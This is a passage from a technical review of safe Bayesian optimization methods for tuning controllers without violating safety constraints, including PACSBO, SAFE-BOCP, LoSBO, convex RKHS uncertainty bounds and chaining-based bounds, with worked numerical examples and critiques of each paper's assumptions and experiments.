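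The successor also uses many more regions. It places N cubes of widths Δ, 2Δ, …, NΔ around every measured input and also treats the whole domain as a region. With three cubes per input, as in its hardware experiment, 30 measured inputs produce 91 regions. The paper applies its theorems to each region separately and concludes that the whole run is safe. That conclusion requires the bound to hold in every region the algorithm relies on, which is less likely than the bound holding in any one of them.

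To save time, the algorithm uses only the neural network's estimate while it searches the cubes for a candidate. Before running the trial, it computes the full bound and checks that the candidate still qualifies.

### What the experiments show

The paper tests the estimator on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. B was too low for two of them, well within the permitted 10%. But these were easy cases, because the test functions were mostly smoother than the random functions the estimator uses. On the whole domain, those random functions have 500 bumps with heights up to 1, so their squared norm before any data averages 500/3, which corresponds to a norm of about 13. For the kernel in the experiments, most of them have norms between about 7 and 20. The paper says that its settings allow norms of up to 500, but a random function reaches that value only if all the bumps have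 full height and coincide.

For a function of norm 5, the new algorithm found the optimum without a safety violation. SafeOpt with B = 25 did not find it in the available rounds, and with B = 1 it tried unsafe inputs. The comparison leaves out SafeOpt with B = 5, so it shows the advantage over a bad guess of B but not how much performance is lost by estimating B instead of knowing it.

A larger comparison used six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. After training a policy for each task, the researchers changed the physics, for example by lengthening the pole or adding wind, and let the algorithm tune a constant correction to the policy's actions. The algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when B was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when B was large.

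Some of this advantage comes from the cubes rather than the estimate of B. In the six-parameter task, a grid with 8 points per dimension has a spacing of 0.14 over the whole domain but 0.007 in the smallest cube. SafeOpt barely explored in the two tasks with the most parameters even when B was small, and the paper attributes this to the coarse grid.

Both algorithms have also tuned two gains of a real rotary pendulum, PACSBO with 15 measurements and its successor over 30 rounds. Neither run had a failure, but each algorithm was run only once.

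The 2025 paper uses inconsistent values of λ, which makes its safety results harder to interpret. Its regression formulas set λ to the squared noise level, 0.0001 in the experiments, but its formula for β assumes λ = 0.01. After one measurement, the noise part of β is 0.37 as printed, but would be 4.3 with λ = 0.0001 throughout. If the software follows the printed formulas, its confidence band is narrower than the theorem requires.

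### Extrapolating from noise-free data

Wenzel and colleagues avoid random functions by studying how ‖μ‖ grows towards ‖f‖ as noise-free measurements get denser. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap between ‖μ‖² and ‖f‖² shrinks like a power of the grid spacing h, an effect called superconvergence. Their first algorithm measures f on finer and finer grids, fits the curve c − c′hᵖ to the values of ‖μ‖², and takes √c as the estimate of ‖f‖. The second, meant to give an upper bound, fits the rate at which the changes in μ between successive grids shrink and sums the remaining changes as a geometric series.

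This can work well, for example for the function x² with the kernel exp(−|x − x′|). On evenly spaced grids of 3, 5 and 9 points from −1 to 1, ‖μ‖² is 2.313, 2.475 and 2.518. The second increase is 3.7 times smaller than the first. If later increases keep shrinking at that rate, they add another 0.016, for a total of 2.535, compared with the true value of 2.533.

In the paper's tests, with up to 513 points in one dimension, both algorithms came within 0.6% of the true norm in all 16 cases where it was known and finite. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but their table contains one exception, a value of 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. An error this small is harmless, but it confirms that the result is an estimate and not a proven bound. Wenzel and colleagues also say that the convergence theory is exact but that applying it to finitely many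 points is partly heuristic. Both algorithms would miss a spike that falls between the points of the finest grid.

The method does not work with noisy measurements. If measurements of x² on 513 points had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, a curve through all of them would also fit the errors, which would add about 13 to a squared norm of 2.5. A finer grid would add more. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy measurements to future work. Their theory also excludes the squared-exponential kernel, and the dense grids limit the method to a few dimensions.

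They also assume that measuring f anywhere is safe. This is realistic when f is a computation, because evaluating it at a bad input only wastes computing time, whereas trying a bad input on a drone could cause a crash. In their control example, f is an existing controller for a chemical reactor that is too slow to run in real time, and they want to replace it with a fast approximation. They estimated the norm at 46.0 and built an approximation from 50 random points. The error bound held at every point they checked on a 100 × 100 grid.

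### Where the global parameter went

PACSBO and its successor make β depend on the region and can correct B where they have measurements. But their allowance for unseen variation still has a global scale, ᾱ, which the user sets before the first trial. ᾱ has the same units as B. If an engineer records the scores in centimetres instead of metres and keeps the kernel unchanged, ‖f‖ becomes 100 times larger. The measured part of the estimate grows with it, but the random part doesn't unless the engineer also multiplies ᾱ by 100.

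The estimated bound also depends on the choice of regions. In one dimension, the 2025 experiments use 500 bumps per unit of width, so a cube of width 0.1 gets 50. Before any data, the random functions on that cube have a typical norm of 4.1, compared with 13 for the whole domain. Part of the local reduction in caution therefore comes from this rule, not from evidence that f is smooth there. The confidence level is a third choice that affects the bound, because a larger γ lets the algorithm discard more of the rough functions.

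These parameters may still be easier to choose than B. An engineer can plot the random functions and judge whether the real score might vary as sharply, which is more intuitive than judging a norm. The choice of ᾱ also hardly matters in a densely measured region, because the average of σ² is small there.

Fiedler and colleagues' argument against tuning β on the machine applies equally to estimating B, because each measurement is a trial that has to be safe, and the first ones take place before there is a reliable estimate. PACSBO and its successor avoid a separate data-gathering phase. They start from the seed set, use only trials that their own bound has certified, and rely on the random functions to keep B large while data are scarce. Tokmak and colleagues add that SafeOpt also starts from a guess but never corrects it. The 2025 paper notes that the Lipschitz-based alternative of Fiedler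 and colleagues requires a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit, which are usually unknown as well.

This reply is fair as a comparison with SafeOpt, but it doesn't make the first steps safe. With the 2025 settings on the whole domain and a single seed score of 1, the average squared norm of the random functions is about 143, of which the seed score contributes 1 and the random remainder 142. The safety of the first step away from the seed therefore depends on the user's choice of ᾱ and N̂.

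The same researchers later returned to assuming that B is known. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) present an algorithm that lets several machines tune their controllers together while each communicates only with its neighbours. They set B = 1 for an artificial function that has norm 1 under one kernel, but the algorithm uses a different kernel, under which the norm may not be 1. For a simulated convoy of trucks, where a reward of −1 can mean a collision, they use B = 5 without giving a reason. The algorithm improved the trucks' spacing over 50 trials without a safety violation.

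## Setting the multiplier by feedback, or testing safety without it

PACSBO and its successor still require the user to set a scale for unseen variation before the first trial. SAFE-BOCP, the algorithm from *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, needs neither that scale nor a norm bound. It raises β when too many trials are unsafe and lowers it when few are, which limits how often violations happen but does not rule them out. Other methods aim for no violations, and either certify inputs without β or replace the band μ(x) ± βσ(x).

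### Raising β after violations

Conformal prediction techniques adjust a model's prediction intervals according to how often they have missed the true value. The online version makes this correction after every observation, and SAFE-BOCP applies it to β. The user chooses the number of trials T and a target rate α, and the algorithm guarantees that at most αT trials will be unsafe.

After each trial, it updates a running excess e:

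eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + η(errₜ − α′).

Here errₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and α′ is a working target somewhat below α. The multiplier is then

βₜ = Φ⁻¹((1 + eₜ)/2),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function and the formula treats any eₜ below 0 as 0 and any eₜ above 1 as 1. At e = 0, β is 0 and the algorithm may try any input whose predicted score clears the threshold. At e = 1, β is infinite and only the seed set remains.

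The working target is

α′ = ( αT − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η ) / (T − 1).

For T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting excess of 0, α′ is 0.276. Each unsafe trial then raises e by 1.45 and each safe one lowers it by 0.55. If the very first trial is unsafe and the following ones are safe, β develops like this:

| Trial | Excess e | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsafe) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
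| 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0 |

With these settings, the algorithm responds to a violation with one trial in the seed set and two moderately cautious ones, then ignores σ again. A smaller η makes β change more gradually but uses up more of the budget. With η = 0.1, a violation raises e by only 0.09, but α′ falls to 0.082.

The guarantee follows from counting. Suppose the last unsafe trial happens in round s. An infinite β would have prevented it, so eₛ was below 1. By the update rule, there were then fewer than (1 − e₁)/η + α′(s − 1) unsafe trials before round s. Adding the last one gives a total below

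1 + (1 − e₁)/η + α′(T − 1) = αT.

This argument doesn't use the kernel or the norm or smoothness of f, so it holds even if the Gaussian process is completely wrong. It does require that the seeds are safe, that the engineer can tell when a trial was unsafe, and that the run can continue afterwards.

It also requires α′ to be at least zero, as does the published proof, although the paper states the theorem for every α above zero. αT must therefore be at least 1 + (1 − e₁)/η, which is always more than 1, so no setting of SAFE-BOCP guarantees a run without violations. In the example, the smallest valid target is 3%, which allows one unsafe trial in 50.

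### What a violation rate permits

SafeOpt's δ limits the probability that a run contains any violation, whereas the α in SAFE-BOCP permits violations in every run. With α = 0.3, a run of 50 flights may include 15 unsafe ones, and a flight that scrapes the floor counts the same as one that destroys the drone. Feedback also cannot prevent the first violation, because β rises only after a violation occurs.

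The limit applies to the run as a whole, so unsafe trials may come in clusters. In the example, 20 safe trials in a row would lower e to −11. The algorithm could then make eight unsafe trials in a row with β still at 0. The guarantee allows such a streak, although it is unlikely because the model would learn from each failure.

β is also still the same at every input. A violation at one end of the domain makes the algorithm more cautious at the other end, and safe trials in a gentle region lower β near a cliff.

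### Noisy feedback and the experiments

With noisy measurements, the engineer can't be sure whether a trial was unsafe. The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a trial as unsafe if the measured score is less than h + ω. It sets the margin ω so that the noise on any one trial exceeds it with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). The number of unsafe trials then stays within αT with probability at least 1 − δ. For T = 25, δ = 0.1 and Gaussian noise, ω is 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

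The published proof assumes that a trial in the seed set never counts as unsafe, but noisy measurements can cause this to happen. The conclusion still holds, because a false alarm only makes the algorithm more cautious. But if the seed set is only slightly above the threshold, false alarms may keep the algorithm from exploring beyond it.

If the noise distribution is unknown, the user can estimate ω from noise samples. For T = 25 and δ = 0.1, the permitted tail probability is 0.0042, and by the paper's inequality the user would need about 85,000 samples to be 95% sure that the estimated ω meets this limit.

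The paper's simulations compare SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a constraint function of norm 1.69 and average the results over 1,000 runs. With the correct kernel and B at or above the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials in 20 rounds and reached about 83% of the best possible value. SAFE-BOCP was allowed two unsafe trials in 20 and reached 84.5%, so tolerating unsafe trials gained little when SafeOpt's assumptions held.

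SAFE-BOCP was more useful when the length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate then rose above 10%, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 10% target and reached 87.5%. SafeOpt found better inputs than SAFE-BOCP, but only by making more unsafe trials. In another test with the same length scale, 50 rounds and a 30% target, SafeOpt's violation rate was above the target for much of the run, while SAFE-BOCP's never exceeded it.

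The version for noisy feedback met its target under both kernels. SafeOpt had the stricter target of avoiding all violations in 90% of runs. With the wrong length scale, it met this target only when the noise variance was at least 0.1, even though B was ten times the true norm under the correct kernel. More noise made SafeOpt safer because its formula for β includes the noise level.

A test with film ratings fits the idea of a violation rate better than a test with a drone, because a few disappointing films do no lasting harm and the user's rating shows at once whether a trial was unsafe. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. For ten users with 100 recommendations each, SafeOpt with B = 3 missed its target of zero unsafe recommendations, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each target.

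### Scaling σ on held-out data

Feedback can come from prediction errors instead of violations. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) describe a controller for industrial processes such as connected water tanks. A Gaussian process learns what a linear model of the process leaves out, and a Lyapunov test containing βσ(x) limits what the controller may do, much as in the pendulum work. To correct an overconfident model, they set some data aside and find a factor c ≥ 1 for which the interval μ ± 1.96cσ contains at least 95% of the held-out points. The safety test then uses cσ instead of σ. This is the same as multiplying β by c, so the correction is again one number for the whole space.

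Tonini and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds if the calibration uses held-out data and takes place only between runs. This is true if the original band was valid, because c is never below 1 and a valid band remains valid when widened. But in that case the band needed no correction, and it would not matter which data were used to find c.

If the original band was too narrow, the calibration doesn't repair the guarantee. The theorem requires the band to hold at every state and time, while the calibration checks whether 95% of individual points lie inside a narrower interval. The held-out points also come from states the system has already visited safely. In the earlier example of a plateau that ends in a cliff, the model would predict held-out points on the plateau almost perfectly, so the factor would be 1 and give no warning of the cliff. The printed algorithm can also update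 c every few steps during the experiment, which contradicts the condition that calibration happens only between runs.

The correction may have to be large. In simulations of a system with two state variables, the nominal 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test points in the first three of twelve rounds, so they evidently do not include the correction. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation proportional to σ, c would have to be about 4.1 to reach 95% coverage in those rounds, which would raise the reported β from 2.54 to about 10. From the fourth round on, the intervals contained every test point.

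The reported β doesn't seem to come from the theorem either. The paper's formula for β contains the norm bound and the information gain, so β should grow as data accumulate. Yet it stays at 2.54 in all twelve rounds, while the data set grows from 100 to 3,400 points. This value equals √(2 ln(1/δ)), which contains neither term, for δ = 0.04. The 2.80 used for the water tanks equals the same expression for δ = 0.02.

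Neither simulation had a violation. The tank levels stayed between 45% and 87% for about 2,000 seconds, whereas one level had dipped to 44.8% without the safety test. Tonini and colleagues warn that safety depends on well-calibrated uncertainty and recommend regular coverage checks. These checks are worth doing because they can detect a band that is too narrow where data exist, but they can't certify that the next step outwards is safe.

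### LoSBO: certifying inputs without β

Fiedler and colleagues remove β from the safety test in Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), the Lipschitz-based variant from their 2024 comparison. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant L for f and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. Suppose a trial at x′ returned the score y′. The true score there is at least y′ − E, and it can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x, so

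f(x) ≥ f(x′) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y′ − E − L·d(x, x′).

LoSBO adds x to the safe set if the right-hand side is at least h. The seeds are safe by assumption and every later input passes this test, so by induction the algorithm never tries an unsafe input. Given L and E, this holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

The safety proof holds for any β, kernel or norm. LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process and uses SafeOpt's rules to pick the next trial from the safe set, but a bad model can only waste trials. The earlier objection to tuning β on the machine therefore doesn't apply, and an engineer can change β during a run if exploration is too slow.

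With L = 2 and E = 0.2, LoSBO uses a score of 1 at the seed to certify every setting within (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.40 of it. If the setting at 0.4 then returns 0.9, the safe set extends to 0.4 + (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.75. The original SafeOpt reached the same distances in the running example with β = 2, but LoSBO reaches them with any β.

In the comparison on 100 functions of norm 10, LoSBO had no violations in a million runs. Only 0.018% of its runs never started exploring, compared with 30.40% for SafeOpt with the correct norm bound. LoSBO's average final performance was 90.90%, slightly better than the 88.75% of SafeOpt with β = 2. LoSBO also explored with β = 2, which is too small for a valid confidence band on functions of norm 10. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that the resulting optimism explains the good performance.

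In the test with a length scale four times too long, LoSBO lost less performance than SafeOpt with the rigorous formula. LoSBO's safety doesn't depend on the length scale.

LoSBO had nearly ideal information in the tests, with an L just above each function's steepest slope and the exact noise limit. Fiedler and colleagues say they also drew the starting points from the stretch around the function's maximum where f is at least h + E. Such a starting point has room for LoSBO's noise margin, and no unsafe gap separates it from the best input. SafeOpt with B = 10 also had correct information, so the comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how LoSBO behaves when L is a guess. If L is half the true value, the certified distance is twice as long as it should be.

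### What LoSBO costs

L and E, which replace B and β, are also global, so one steep region still shortens the steps everywhere. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge these two numbers better than a norm, because L limits the rate of change and E limits the sensor error. They reject estimating L on the machine for the same reason they reject tuning β there.

Their proof also allows the noise limit to vary with the input and over time, so an engineer who knows where the sensor is worse can use a smaller E elsewhere. They mention a similar extension for slopes, in which the allowed drop can be any increasing function of distance, but this function is the same across the whole space.

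When E equals the true noise limit, a setting whose true score is at the threshold is safe, but its measured score may fall below it and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice that limit in their experiments.

LoSBO also can't average out noise, because its test uses one measurement at a time. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1 and E is 0.2. If a setting's true score is 0.1 above the threshold, its measurements can be at most 0.2 above the threshold. Subtracting E leaves no margin, so LoSBO can't certify any neighbour, however often it repeats the trial. SafeOpt with L = 2 could narrow its band there and eventually certify settings almost 0.05 away. A stretch of low but safe scores may therefore stop LoSBO but not SafeOpt.

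This is related to why LoSBO has no exploration guarantee. SafeOpt's proof of progress relies on the safe set growing as the band narrows. In LoSBO the band doesn't affect the safe set, so the proof doesn't apply. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore on some functions, though they saw none in their experiments. They argue that the user can respond by changing β. That may improve the choice of trials, but it can't help at a barrier like the one above, because β doesn't affect which inputs pass the test.

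The simple certificate makes higher-dimensional problems easier. Each measurement certifies a ball of radius (y′ − E − h)/L around its input, so the safe set is a union of balls. LoS-GP-UCB, a second algorithm from the same paper, searches each ball for the input with the highest μ(x) + βσ(x) and needs no grid. LoSBO's safety proof still applies, but the algorithm drops SafeOpt's expanders, so like Safe-UCB it could get stuck at a local optimum.

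### The tightest band for a given norm bound

LoSBO discards the norm bound. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, keep it and discard the multiplier. They ask how high and how low f(x) could be if f has norm at most B and every measurement is within E of the true value. For any list of values c at a set of distinct inputs, cᵀK⁻¹c is the squared norm of the smoothest function that takes those values. The upper bound at x is therefore the solution of

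maximize cₓ subject to cᵀK⁻¹c ≤ B² and |cᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ E for every measurement,

where c contains the values at the measured inputs and at x, and K is the kernel matrix for all of them. Minimizing cₓ gives the lower bound. Both are convex problems, which a computer can solve reliably, and no valid bound based on the same assumptions can be tighter.

In the running example, with a single measured score of 1 at the seed, B = 2 and E = 0.1, the lowest possible value at x is 0.9k − √(4 − 0.81)·√(1 − k²), where k is the kernel value between x and the seed. This value stays above zero up to a distance of 0.48 from the seed, so the convex bound certifies points that far away. The formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, with R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, gives β = 5.7, and the Gaussian process band certifies points only up to a distance of 0.14. The convex bound reaches more than three times as far with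 the same B, and it holds with certainty if the noise limit is right.

The noise may follow any distribution within that limit, or even be a constant bias. A new measurement can never widen the band, whereas the Gaussian process band can widen when β grows. If no function of norm at most B agrees with the data to within E, the problem has no solution, and the user knows that B, E or both are too small.

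Scharnhorst and colleagues tested the method on a wavy function of two variables, with 100 measurements and noise of at most 1. On a slice where the function varies by about 36, the band's average width was 8.93 with measurements on a regular grid and 18.96 with measurements at random positions. A faster closed-form version of their bound gave widths of 21.13 and 34.62. They also discuss a Gaussian process band whose β is at least B. Since B was 1,200 here, σ would have to average less than 0.004 for that band to be as narrow as 8.93. A safe explorer can't spread its measurements evenly over the domain, so the widths for random positions are the better guide, though its band may be even wider.

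The norm bound remains a global assumption, and Scharnhorst and colleagues show that without it no finite data set can limit f at a new input. The bound also limits the total roughness of f over the whole domain. Without noise, the band is μ(x) ± σ(x)√(B² − ‖μ‖²), as derived earlier. With B = 5, the factor √(B² − ‖μ‖²) is 4.8 for the drone with smooth scores and 2.7 for the one with jagged scores. The jagged drone gets the narrower band because its measurements already account for most of the roughness that B allows. This is correct if B really is 5. If B was a guess, jagged scores are a reason to doubt it, yet the band narrows as the scores get more jagged, until ‖μ‖ reaches B.

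The computation is also heavier because each bound at each input needs its own optimization. A grid of 10,000 settings needs 10,000 optimizations per round for the lower bound alone. Scharnhorst and colleagues reduce the computation with a reformulated problem (the dual), in which any approximate solution still gives a valid but wider bound. The algorithm can therefore stop each optimization early without losing safety.

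### Replacing σ with the size of a neighbourhood

Liu and Kok (2026), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, replace σ instead. Chaining is a technique from probability theory that approximates each input by a nearby representative and bounds the difference between the two function values. If f is a draw from a Gaussian process, the difference f(x) − f(x′) has standard deviation

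d(x, x′) = √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) ).

The Gaussian tail bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ)) · d(x, x′).

This is still a local quantity times a global multiplier, which is 2.7 for δ = 0.05 and 3.3 for δ = 0.01 at every input. With δ = 0.05 and a noise-free score of 1 at the seed, the inequality certifies settings within 0.37 of the seed, compared with 0.47 for the Gaussian process band with β = 2. The inequality's probability applies to one input fixed in advance, but a safe explorer chooses its inputs after seeing the data.

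The practical algorithm sorts the measured inputs into groups, centres the interval for a new input on the average score of the nearest group, and uses that group's diameter in place of d(x, x′). The diameter doesn't depend on how far away the new input is, so the interval doesn't widen as the algorithm moves away from its data. If the nearest group contains a single input, its diameter is zero and so is the width of the interval. Under the printed rule for the number of groups, every interval has zero width if there are exactly 4, 16 or 256 distinct measured inputs.

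Liu and Kok report good results on six regression data sets, using a score that penalizes wide intervals and missed points (lower is better). At the 99% level on robot-arm data, their method scored 0.40, compared with 1.42 for the 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues and 2.03 for ordinary Gaussian process intervals. But they split each data set at random, so most test points had training points around them. A safe explorer has to predict just beyond its data, where an interval that ignores distance from the data is least reliable.

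The method also keeps several global assumptions. The user fits one kernel to all the data, and the paper assumes that f has a bounded norm and the noise is sub-Gaussian. Its inequality, however, treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process, and such draws usually don't have a bounded norm. The interval contains no norm bound, so with the same measured inputs and fitted kernel, it would be equally wide for a function of norm 2 and one of norm 200.
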